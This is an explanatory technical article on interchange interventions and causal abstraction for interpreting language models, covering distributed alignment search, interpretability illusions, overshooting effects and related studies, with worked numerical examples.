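| Relation between the two sentences' | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| object noun phrases | 38.3% | 0.7% |
| negations | 21.4% | 0.7% |
| object adjectives | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| subject quantifiers | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| verbs | 11.4% | 0.4% |
| subject noun phrases | 6.7% | 1.0% |
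| subject nouns | 5.5% | 1.2% |

The best result, 383 of the 1,000 examples (38.3%), is for the object noun phrases at layer 4, above the adjective position in the premise. It is an outlier, since the median for BERT's 13 relations is 11.4%.

Geiger and colleagues prefer cliques to a simple count of successes because the program holds without exception within a clique. They also say that one impactful pair guarantees that the network uses the variable. But this guarantee covers very little, because a clique of 383 examples contains 73,153 pairs and only one of them has to be impactful. A count of the impactful pairs in each clique would make the percentages much easier to interpret.

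The LSTM's largest clique for any relation contains only 2.5% of the examples, so the method doesn't find large cliques in every network. However, the LSTM is a weak comparison. It was less accurate than a simple model that ignores word order, which scored 54.0%, so there was little reason to expect logical structure in it. A better control would be a network that solves the task without using the proposed variable.

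*Inducing Causal Structure* comes closer to such a control. The researchers trained BERT models on MQNLI with additional sentences, made by exchanging phrases between examples. These models answered perfectly but had a very low IIA for the relation between the verb phrases, including their objects. When the researchers trained BERT on the swaps, both accuracy and IIA were nearly 100%, as long as the variable was placed at layer 6 or later. The low scores show that correct answers don't guarantee success on swaps. But the researchers tested only the states above the verb of the first sentence, so the models may have held the relation elsewhere.

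In the 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues also compared the program for the object noun phrases with 22 similar programs, whose intermediate variable depended on one more word or on one or two fewer. None of these alternatives produced a larger clique, but some came close. One that added the subject noun of the premise reached 37.2%, only 11 examples fewer than the original. Half of the alternatives fell below 17%, and the lowest reached 8.8%. The swaps therefore rule out some alternatives convincingly, but the evidence for preferring this exact program to the closest ones depends on only a few examples from one sample.

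### Where probes and swaps disagree

The same study mapped the results for the object noun phrases across layers and positions. Probes could read the relation at nearly every location tested, but swaps that should have changed the answer had a high success rate at only a few. The probe results alone would give us no good reason to pick layer 4 at the adjective position over dozens of other locations.

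A successful swap at a location is informative because the rule specifies which answers should change and how. Failure at other locations is harder to interpret. Later layers may not use the relation encoded there, but the network may also have copies of it elsewhere, or use it alongside other information that the swap disturbs. Geiger and colleagues make a similar point about MoNLI, where BERT might store *lexrel* at different locations for different inputs, or in only some of a vector's numbers. A search that swaps one whole vector at a time, always at the same location, would miss both cases.

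### What "partially" means

Both studies conclude that BERT partially follows the logical program, but the limitations differ. For MoNLI, the main limitation is that the result holds for only some inputs. The four cliques don't overlap, and together they contain 245 examples, about 9% of the dataset. Swapping one state between two examples in the same clique has the effect that swapping *lexrel* should have, but swaps between cliques can fail.

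For MQNLI, "partially" also means that each test covers only one of the program's relations, with its own location and its own clique. The cliques for different relations need not share any examples, so there may be no sentence pair for which BERT computes all the relations in the tree. Separate tests also don't show that BERT builds the relation between phrases from the relations between their words, as the program does.

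The researchers had also fine-tuned both BERT models on their tasks. The MQNLI model's training included labels for the same relations that the swaps tested for, and without those labels its accuracy was only 54.5%. The MoNLI model never received labels for *lexrel* itself. But in sentences without "not", *lexrel* matches the correct answer, so general NLI training had already rewarded the model for telling the two word relations apart.

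## When does a logical program count as a description of the network?

A successful swap is evidence that one location in a network plays the role of one variable. But a program has several variables, connected by rules. The program for the negation task works out *lexrel*, checks for "not" and combines the two. To claim that a network follows this program, we have to match every variable with a part of the network and show that the parts together respond to interventions as the program does. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a general definition of this relation.

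### Two routes to the same result

An alignment assigns each variable of the program its own part of the network, without overlaps, and may leave the rest of the network unassigned. It also includes a rule for translating the states of each part into values of the variable, such as "an output score above 0 means true". The program is a causal abstraction of the network under this alignment if two procedures always give the same result:

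1. Intervene on the network, let it run, and translate its states into values of the program's variables.
2. Translate the intervention into the program's terms, make it in the program, and let the program run.

As an equation, this is

τ(N with i) = P with ω(i)

Here N is the network, P is the program, and i is an intervention on the network. The function τ translates states, and ω translates interventions. The equation must hold for every input and for every intervention that has a counterpart in the program. It applies to the intermediate variables as well as the output.

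In swap experiments, an intermediate state that arises on some input must stand for the value the program computes for that input, so researchers can't choose its translation freely. If two inputs produce the same state but the program gives them different values, no translation exists and the alignment fails.

Geiger and colleagues use a small network that computes "p and q" as an example. Its two hidden units are h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q, and the network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8.

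| p | q | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 0 | 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | false |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

The program copies p into a variable V₁ and q into a variable V₂, then returns "V₁ and V₂". Suppose we align V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂. Swapping the first unit from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) fails, as it did in the earlier network for "p and q". The program returns "true", but the units add up to only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The program is therefore not a causal abstraction of the network under this alignment.

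The network does follow the program, but we have to look at different quantities to see this. Let a = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ and b = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂. Apart from rounding, a always equals p and b always equals q. If we align V₁ with a and V₂ with b, the same swap sets a to 1 and leaves b at 1. In terms of the original units, this gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, and the network answers "true". All other swaps also succeed.

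The new quantities are the old ones in a coordinate system rotated by 20 degrees. Training doesn't favor storing each variable in its own unit, because the next layer can use any weighted sum of units just as easily. A test on single units may therefore fail only because the variable lies along a direction that combines several units.

### Allowing for exceptions

In the example, the alignment with single units fails on only one of the 16 ordered pairs for each variable, giving an IIA of 93.75%, but even one failure rules out exact abstraction. Geiger and colleagues therefore also define approximate abstraction, in which researchers choose how to measure the mismatch between the two results, how often to sample each intervention, and how to summarise the mismatches in a single number. IIA compares only the outputs and takes the average. A researcher who cares about the worst case would take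 the largest mismatch instead, and by that measure the alignment with single units fails completely.

A program with a low average score can also describe a network well on some inputs. Li and colleagues gave the language model Gemma 2 2B lists of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who had filled a certain container. Their proposed program finds the answer by the statement's place in the list. Only 24% of pairs of inputs passed the swap test in both directions. But the program worked mainly for the first three statements and the last one, and failed mainly for the six in between, so it describes the model well on inputs that we can specify in advance.

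Lorenz and Tull (2026) point out in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that researchers don't agree on which version of causal abstraction suits which purpose. They add a stricter version, in which the program's behaviour under intervention must correspond to the network's, and each rule of the program must also correspond to its own part of the network.

### Passing one variable at a time

If a researcher tests each variable separately, even a perfect score for every variable doesn't show that the program describes the network. Suppose a network for "p and q" has three units, A = p, B = q and C = "p and q". It outputs "true" when A and B are both on, or when C is on while A and B are both off. The second case never arises on a real input, so the network's output is always correct.

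We align V₁ with A and V₂ with B, and leave C unassigned. Swapping A or B alone gives the program's output for every pair of inputs. But if we start from the base (1, 1) and replace both A and B with their values from (0, 0), the program returns "false", while the network outputs "true" because C is still on. The program is therefore not a causal abstraction of this network, although each variable has an IIA of 100%. We could also have found the problem by switching C on during a run on (0, 0).

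Testing variables in combination takes many more swaps than testing them one at a time. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that takes two pairs of shapes and checks whether the shapes are the same in both pairs or different in both. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which gives 81² = 6,561 swaps for each of the two intermediate variables and 81³ = 531,441 for both together. A computer can run all of them for a network this small, but a study of a language model has to rely on samples.

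In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026), Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues compared more than 30 measures on systems whose correct explanations they knew, including logic circuits and a simulated processor. They also designed six experiments, each with a valid explanation and a subtly invalid one. IIA distinguished the valid explanation from the invalid one in only two experiments, while their own measure did so in all six. Their measure intervenes on several variables at once, can score intermediate variables, and disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation assigns to no variable, to check that they have no effect. Without that check, it missed two of the invalid explanations.

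Random sampling can also miss rare errors. If a wrong program gives the wrong result for a share p of interventions, n random tests reveal at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, it takes about 300 tests to have a 95% chance of finding an error. When Méloux and colleagues tested this on transformers of increasing size, the number of tests they needed depended on how rare the error was, not on the size of the network.

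### Learning which directions to swap

In the two-unit network, we could work out the right directions from the weights. In BERT, with 768 numbers per state, there are more than 10⁵⁶ ways to choose even 32 individual units, and infinitely many directions. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds the directions by training:

1. Choose a location in the network and a number of directions for each variable.
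2. Start with arbitrary directions at right angles to one another, and swap the states' components along them between many pairs of inputs.
3. Measure how far the network's outputs are from the program's, and adjust the directions to reduce the difference. The network's weights stay fixed.
4. Repeat until the score stops improving, then measure the IIA, ideally on new pairs.

The swap itself is

new state = h_b + RRᵀ(h_s − h_b)

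where h_b is the base's state, h_s is the source's state, and the columns of R are the directions, each of length 1. Rᵀ measures how far the two states differ along these directions, and R turns the result back into a change to the state.

For example, take a single direction (0.6, 0.8), the base state (2, 1) and the source state (1, 3). The base's component along this direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the source's is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3. The difference is 1, so the swap adds 1 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base, which gives (2.6, 1.8). The new state has the source's component of 3 along the direction and keeps the base's component of 1 along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6).

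Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects match. The program computes whether each pair is equal, then compares the results. DAS found directions for both intermediate variables with an IIA of 100% in the first layer, whereas alignments with individual units reached at most 73%. The researchers then looked for the identity of the first object within the directions found for the first pair's equality. That search reached 51%, about what guessing would give. This suggests that the directions held the relation between the two objects and not the objects themselves.

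DAS can also help distinguish programs that give the same outputs. "(A and B) or C" always has the same value as "(A or C) and (B or C)", so a network's outputs can't show which one it computes. In the GPT-2 model that Li and colleagues trained on this task, DAS found a location where swaps of "A and B" almost always succeeded. This is evidence for the first program, because only that program has "A and B" as a variable.

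### A perfect score on the negation task

The same 2023 paper returned to MoNLI, the negation dataset on which BERT had earlier followed the program only within small groups of examples. This time, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 examples until it answered all of them and a held-out set correctly. They searched for directions in the state at the special first token. These are the IIAs with 256 directions per variable:

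| Variables in the program | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *lexrel* and "not" | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| *lexrel* only | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| identity of one of the two words | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

At layer 9, every swap gave the program's answer, including those that took *lexrel* from one source and "not" from another. When the researchers replaced the learned directions with the individual units closest to them, the score for both variables dropped to 0.51. The figures in the table are the best of three runs and, according to its caption, come from the pairs used to learn the directions, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

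Geiger and colleagues then searched within the directions for *lexrel*, as they had in the equality task, but this time half of the directions were enough to swap the identity of a single word, with an IIA of 0.98. They concluded that the location held representations of the two words, from which the later layers could compute the relation.

The base "not trees, so not elms" and the source "pugs, so dogs" show how this produces a perfect score. The swap copies both "pugs" and "dogs" into the base, and their relation comes with them. Later layers determine that the first word is more specific, apply the base's "not" and answer "neutral". The program gives the same answer, although the copied state need not represent *lexrel* separately from the words.

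The program with *lexrel* is still a causal abstraction, because the definition allows many states to stand for one value. Here the value "specific to general" would cover every pair in which the first word is the more specific one. But a more detailed program, which stores the two words and compares them later, also fits. A perfect IIA therefore doesn't show that the network has already computed the variable at that location. The search for the first object's identity tested this directly in the equality task, and claims to have found a logical relation need a similar test.

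### A circuit for adding one

A more recent study applies the whole method to a task whose program comes from theory. Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, trained small transformers to add one to a binary number. Theorists had already written a program for this task in B-RASP, a simple language for logical computations that transformers are able to carry out. Lu and colleagues wanted to know whether training leads to the same program. For each bit of the result, it has three variables:

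- copied bit = the corresponding bit of the input
- carry = 1 if all lower bits of the input are 1, otherwise 0
- output = copied bit XOR carry

For example, adding one to 1011 (eleven) gives 1100 (twelve):

| | Highest bit | Second bit | Third bit | Lowest bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest bit has no bits below it, so its carry is always 1 and the bit always flips.

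The main transformer had two layers and 403,840 parameters, the adjustable numbers set by training. It answered every test number correctly at all five lengths, from 8 to 24 bits. The researchers ran DAS with a single direction per variable at four locations, after the attention component and after the feed-forward component of each layer. They learned a direction from 2,000 pairs of inputs and tested it on 1,000 others, separately for each bit. The theory predicts that attention copies the bit and that feed-forward components compute the carry and the output. These are the IIAs for 16-bit numbers:

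| Location | Copied bit | Carry | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, after attention | **0.98** | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1, after feed-forward | 0.83 | **0.96** | 0.59 |
| Layer 2, after attention | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Layer 2, after feed-forward | 0.66 | 0.92 | **0.97** |
| Best score in an untrained network | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Each variable scored highest at the location the theory predicted, and these locations follow the order of the computation. The highest scores stayed at 0.95 or above for all lengths.

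Lu and colleagues also tracked the scores during training. The 16-bit network had memorised its training examples by about step 1,800 but only began to solve new ones much later, a delay known as grokking. The lowest of the three scores stayed below about 0.56 until step 12,500. The score for the copied bit then rose around step 14,500, the score for the carry around step 16,000 and the score for the output around step 17,200. By step 18,600, all three were above 0.95 and the network solved more than 99% of new examples.

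In this study, linear probes also read all three variables with at least 97% accuracy. But when the researchers swapped states along the probes' directions instead of those learned by DAS, the IIA was only 0.68 to 0.82. Here too, the best direction for reading a variable was not the best one for changing it.

A second method, a sparse autoencoder, found similar directions without any information about the program. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild internal states from a few active features at a time. For each variable, the direction of one feature had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.91 with the direction from DAS, where 1 means identical. Two random directions in 128 dimensions would typically score between -0.1 and 0.1. The DAS directions are therefore unlikely to be artifacts of the search, which is a risk with any method that searches for the strongest effect.

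### What the scores should have been

The high score for the output variable is weak evidence that the network used XOR, because any accurate network should score highly there. After the last layer, the network does little or nothing except multiply the state by a matrix to score the possible symbols. The difference between the matrix's weights for "1" and for "0" is therefore a direction that holds the answer, and swapping along it transfers the answer.

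This also makes the training curve puzzling. The network answered all its training examples correctly by step 1,800, so swapping the answer between two of them at the last layer should already have worked by then. But the score for the output variable didn't rise until around step 17,200.

As a control, Lu and colleagues replaced XOR in the program with OR. The output variable then scored only 0.54, which they take as evidence that DAS does not find high scores for just any program. But the two programs nearly always agree. OR and XOR differ only when the copied bit and the carry are both 1. A bit with m lower bits has a carry of 1 with probability 1/2ᵐ, so for random 16-bit numbers the average share of bits on which they differ is

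1/16 × 1/2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) ≈ 6%

The programs therefore agree on about 94% of bits. The study used only pairs of inputs that differ in the tested variable. On these pairs, copying the network's own answer from the source input would match the OR program about 97% of the time. DAS looks for the direction with the highest score, and a direction that scores well above 0.9 exists at the last layer, so the method should not give a result of 0.54.

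Several other figures raise the same question:

- **The output after the first attention component (0.52).** The output equals the copied bit unless there is a carry, and carries are rare in the higher bits. Swapping along the direction for the copied bit, which works 98% of the time at this location, should therefore pass about 90% of the tests for the output.
- **The carry after the last layer (0.92).** Take two inputs with different carries but the same output bit. By the rule, swapping the carry should flip the answer in both directions. But a swap that adds some amount to one input's score takes the same amount from the other's, so it can't push both across the threshold the same way. Half of the pairs are of this kind, which limits the score to about 0.75, unless a final normalisation step changes the picture.
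- **The copied bit when AND replaces XOR (0.98).** Lu and colleagues explain that this score stays high because only the rule for the output has changed. But IIA compares the network's answer with the program's, and the program's answer depends on that rule. A swap that transfers the bit perfectly would match the AND program on only about 44% of pairs.

The tests may have used inputs with a carry about half the time, although the paper describes uniform sampling. That would explain the 0.52, but the OR program should then still have scored about 0.83. It seems more likely that the scoring differed from its description. Until someone clarifies this, the wrong programs are not much use as controls.

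The sampling also limits what the other scores can show. Both inputs in a pair always have different values of the tested variable, and with XOR, changing either the copied bit or the carry always flips the output. The correct output therefore flips in every test, and no test checks that the output stays the same when the value does. For the highest of 16 bits, the carry is 1 for only two of the 65,536 possible inputs, so every test of that carry involves one of these two. The carry for the lowest bit never varies, so it can't be tested. Carries are even rarer in the high bits of 24-bit numbers. The researchers sampled 50,000 of these numbers, and for each of the eight highest bits, a sample of that size contains on average less than one number with a carry.

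The best evidence in the study is the score of 0.96 for the carry after the first feed-forward component. A location that held only the copied bit or only the final answer would pass about half of these tests, so neither can explain the result. The score supports the claim that the network computes and uses a carry, at least for the lower bits, where carries are common. But Lu and colleagues counted the program as verified once each variable had passed separately. To test the XOR itself, they could take the copied bit from one input and the carry from another, and check all four combinations of values.

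## Can a swap succeed for the wrong reason?

DAS looks for directions that make swaps succeed, whether or not the network itself uses those directions to carry the variable. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a learned direction can change the output through a path that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs. They call this an interpretability illusion.

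### Three units and a silent path

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

- h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x
- output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The number x reaches the output through h₃. The unit h₁ also holds x, but its outgoing weight is 0. The unit h₂ could affect the output, but it is 0 on every input.

Let the base be 1 and the source 5, so that the two states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5).

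| Swapped part | State after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The direction in the last row lies halfway between h₁ and h₂. The base's component along it is 0.71 and the source's is 3.54, so the swap adds 2.83 times the direction, which raises both h₁ and h₂ by 2. The change in h₁ doesn't affect the output, but h₂ has an outgoing weight of 2, so its change adds 4. The swap works the same way for every pair of inputs, so this direction has an IIA of 100%, even though h₃ still holds the base's number.

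Neither unit could do this alone. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ disconnected, because it differs between inputs but doesn't affect the output, and h₂ dormant, because it could affect the output but doesn't differ between inputs. In the combined direction, the difference in h₁ determines how far the swap moves the state, and part of that movement changes h₂.

Makelov and colleagues admit that the distinction is artificial in this small network. If we rotate the coordinates, the combined direction becomes a coordinate that holds x/√2 and has an outgoing weight of √2, so it appears to carry the number. Of the other two new coordinates, one is disconnected and the other is dormant. They argue that we have less freedom to choose coordinates in a transformer, because a similar rotation would have to mix numbers from different components, such as attention heads and feed-forward layers, which seem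 to do different kinds of work.

### The missing name in GPT-2

To find the same effect in a trained model, Makelov and colleagues used the GPT-2 task with Mary and John, in which a sentence repeats one of two names and the model must complete it with the other. Earlier research on GPT-2 had found four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward component of layer 8 is between the two groups, but the earlier research found no significant role for it.

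Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn two directions for the order of the names, one in this component's 3,072 hidden units and one in the full state after layer 8. They then swapped the value along each direction between sentences that differ only in the order of the first two names. A successful swap should make GPT-2 wrongly predict the repeated name. The correct name's lead is its logit minus the repeated name's logit (logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities), and they measured the percentage of this lead that the swap removed. At 100% the names are tied, and above 100% the wrong name leads.

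| Swapped part | Lead removed | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward component: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Feed-forward component: learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Feed-forward component: everything | −8% | 0.0% |
| State after layer 8: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| State after layer 8: learned direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
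| State after layer 8: everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Swapping the whole component slightly increased the correct name's lead, but swapping a single direction within it removed almost half of that lead. The component has 3,072 hidden dimensions but outputs only 768 numbers, so the disconnected directions, which don't affect the output, span at least 2,304 dimensions. In the full state, every direction is connected to something later in the network, so the researchers instead removed the part of the direction that the three main name-copying heads can't read. This made little difference, and they regard the direction in the full state as genuine.

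The test sentences used new names, objects and places and a new template, so DAS had not simply memorised its training sentences. In the most telling test, the researchers trained DAS on a feed-forward component with random weights and added the resulting change to the real component's output. This removed even more of the lead than the original direction did. The swap's success therefore depends mainly on the component's place between two groups of heads that communicate, and is weak evidence of what the component learned in training.

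### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such directions exist but reject the word "illusion". They think these directions are facts about how networks represent information, and that a good method should find them.

They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. They interpret an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets about 92% of these sentences right and an earlier DAS study of the language model Alpaca reached about 85%. They add that the lead can shrink a lot without changing behaviour. For example, it halves when the correct name's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues respond that several heads write and read the name signal, so a single component that removes almost half of the lead matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.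 Still, nobody would mistake an IIA of 4.2% for success, so this case does little to undermine studies with scores near 100%.

Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to change facts in a larger GPT-2, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These swaps succeeded more often. But Wu and colleagues object that each direction was learned and tested on the same single pair of facts, so the swap only had to produce the source's answer.

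Another objection is to the test that removes the disconnected part. Wu and colleagues apply it to h₃ in the three-unit network, where everyone agrees that the number passes through h₃. Given the outgoing weights (0, 2, 1), the direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, they calculate that swapping along the connected part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly classify h₃ as an illusion.

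However, this calculation uses a direction of length 0.45, while the original test scales every direction to length 1. At length 1, the swap gives the full 5 and h₃ passes. The illusory direction also passes, because in a network with a single output, the connected part of every direction lies along (0, 2, 1). The example therefore can't show whether the test works. But in GPT-2, where the component has 768 outputs, removing the disconnected part had very different effects on the two learned directions.

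The remaining dispute is over what the feed-forward component does before the swap. It might hold two signals about name order that normally cancel out, in which case the swap changes one and leaves the other. Or it might contribute no such signal until the swap creates one. Makelov and colleagues think the second is more likely, because near-perfect cancellation would be a coincidence, and it would have to recur in many feed-forward components that lie between communicating parts of the model. They can't rule out cancellation, since some attention heads do work against each other. Either way, the component as a whole doesn't help GPT-2 choose the right name in these sentences.

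### When a part does more than the whole

Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine removed more of the lead than the full state that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let Δ be the difference between the source's state and the base's, and let w be the gradient, which gives the change in the output per unit of change in each number of the state. To first order, meaning that the output responds in proportion to the change in the state, the effects are

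- whole state: w·Δ
- direction d of length 1: (w·d)(d·Δ)

If we split the state along a full set of directions at right angles to each other, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have a negative combined effect.

For example, let w = (1, 0) and Δ = (1, 2), so the output depends only on the first number.

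| Swapped part | Change in the state | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 2) | 1 |
| First number | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Second number | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Direction (0.85, 0.53) | (1.62, 1) | 1.62 |
| Direction (−0.53, 0.85) | (−0.62, 1) | −0.62 |

The direction (0.85, 0.53), halfway between w and Δ, has the largest effect of any single direction. Its effect is ½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|) = ½(1 + √5) ≈ 1.62. This swap raises the base's first number by 1.62, although the source's is only 1 higher, because the difference in the second number moves the state further along the direction. The remainder has an effect of −0.62 only because it cancels this overshoot; the network has no mechanism that opposes the variable. If we ranked directions by their effect, we would prefer (0.85, 0.53) to (1, 0), even though (1, 0) isolates exactly what the output depends on.

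Comparing a part with the whole also exposes the feed-forward direction in GPT-2. Swapping that direction removed 46.7% of the lead, compared with −8% for the whole component. But a part whose effect doesn't exceed the whole's may still work through the wrong path. In the three-unit network, swapping the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole state, so this comparison would miss the illusion.

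### The objective sets the size of the effect

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable. Training therefore favours a larger effect even after the answer has changed. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the consequences in 14 language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the state after the last layer at the position that gives the answer, where swapping the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input.

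DAS exceeded the effect of replacing the input in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. A second test started from the same directions and changed only the objective, which now penalised any deviation from the effect of replacing the input. DAS then ended a median of 3% away from that effect. In tasks with two possible answers, the typical angle between the gradient and the change in the state was about 80 degrees. At that angle, the theory allows a single direction to have up to about 3.3 times the effect of the whole change.

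The same overshoot can occur on new inputs, so testing on them doesn't solve the problem. On new prompts about facts such as a city's language, DAS still exceeded the whole state in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could. But the excess often disappeared when the researchers built the test pairs differently from the training pairs.

Earlier in the network, a location may contribute only part of the total effect, so Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with swapping the whole state at the same location. In their six smallest models, DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. For example, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to classify the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" as positive or negative. Swapping the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 produced 9% of the effect of replacing the input, while swapping the DAS direction produced 86%. When the researchers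 held all later attention weights at their original values, the DAS effect fell to 9%, so the learned direction had mostly worked by changing which words the later layers attended to.

At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output although swapping the whole state had no significant positive effect, alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input, but we couldn't tell from the DAS score alone that the network doesn't use these locations.

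Changing the objective helped here only when it had the right target. DAS came close to the effect of swapping the whole state at the location when the researchers used that effect as the target. When they instead targeted the effect of replacing the whole input, DAS exceeded the whole-state effect by almost as much as it had with cross-entropy. Even an effect of the right size doesn't guarantee that the direction is right. In the worked example, swapping along Δ itself, the direction (0.45, 0.89), has an effect of exactly 1, the same as swapping the first number, although most of that direction is irrelevant to the output.

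### CausalGym

Effect size also determined a published ranking. CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark by Arora and colleagues, compares seven methods for finding linguistic features in language models on 29 tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. A method scores higher when its swaps change the output more. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the published scores with those for swapping the whole state. The median DAS score was 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as the median for whole-state swaps, depending on model size, and DAS scored higher in 251 of 261 combinations of task and size. Four other methods, which don't train on the effect of the swap, scored higher than whole-state swaps in only 92 of 1,044 comparisons.

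They also found that the released code mixed up the base and source positions, which affected the results on 19 of the tasks. After they corrected this and retrained DAS at five model sizes, it still scored higher than swapping the whole state on all 19. But CausalGym also reports selectivity, the margin over a control task. On that measure, the median ratio of DAS to the whole state was above 1 only in the two smallest of nine models. The higher DAS scores are therefore poor evidence that DAS locates the features better.

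Studies of logical programs usually report IIA, which counts how often a swap produces the predicted answer but doesn't measure the size of its effect, so it reveals an excessive effect only some of the time. At the last layer, swapping the DAS direction had a larger effect than swapping the whole state in 1,103 cases, and its accuracy was significantly higher in 555 of them. In another 317, both swaps had perfect accuracy, so IIA would be the same for a direction with the network's own effect and one with three times that effect.

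### States that no input produces

The illusory swap in the three-unit network creates the state (3, 2, 1), which never occurs on a real input because h₂ is always 0. But swapping h₃ creates (1, 0, 5), which never occurs either, because h₁ and h₃ are always equal. So an unusual state is not enough to show that a swap succeeded for the wrong reason.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that unusual states are hard to avoid. Suppose a network's ordinary states fill a circle of radius 1. If we combine the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Enough swaps of single coordinates will produce states outside almost any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes. The researchers also found shifted states in practice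 with three common methods, including a version of DAS.

They call the shift harmless when the later layers ignore it, as with the mismatched h₁ in (1, 0, 5). The shift is harmful, or "pernicious", when it activates a path that is inactive in ordinary states and so undermines the claim the experiment is meant to support. Their example is a small circuit that answers "A" when the sum of three units is above 0. The third unit is g(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), where g again replaces negative numbers with zero, and it is 0 on all ordinary inputs. The researchers took the state (0, 0, 1, 0), which belongs to class B, and added the difference between the average states of the two classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The circuit then answered "A", as intended, but only because the third unit had risen to 0.5. For the other class-B state, the same addition also produced "A", but through a unit that some ordinary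 class-A inputs activate, so counting successes would not distinguish the two cases.

An unusual state may also be harmless in the contexts tested but change the answer in others. In an extended version of the circuit, a context signal below 1 never triggers a third answer on ordinary states, but after the same addition, any signal above 0.75 triggers it. Researchers would have to test every context to rule this out.

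Grant and colleagues reduced the shift by adding a term to the DAS objective that pulls each swapped state towards the average of ordinary states with the intended values of the variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this term brought the swapped states closer to ordinary ones without lowering IIA. But they stress that closer states can still activate hidden paths, and offer no general method for telling harmful shifts from harmless ones.

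Bao and colleagues (2026) change the target output instead. They argue that rewarding the highest possible probability for one answer encourages overfitting. Their method, CDAS, trains the swap to reproduce the probabilities the model gives to all possible next words on the source input. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests at the last layer, this brought the median effect to between 0.91 and 1.06 times the effect of swapping the whole state. It helped much less at earlier locations. Of the 4,630 locations where swapping the whole state had no significant positive effect, CDAS produced an effect at 3,720, compared with 4,300 for ordinary DAS. This is understandable, because CDAS trains the swap to match the output of the whole source run, even at a location that contributes nothing to that output. Matching the output probabilities also doesn't require the internal state to be one the model would normally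 produce.

### Planting hidden paths

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether DAS uses hidden paths when they are available. They added such paths to GPT-2 and three larger language models. The paths were inactive on every test prompt but could change the answer if a swap pushed the state out of its normal range. Switching the paths off showed exactly which swaps depended on them. For the kinds of path that pushed individual units out of their normal range, 81% to 100% of successful DAS swaps on a task of choosing "he" or "she" got more than half of their margin from a planted path.

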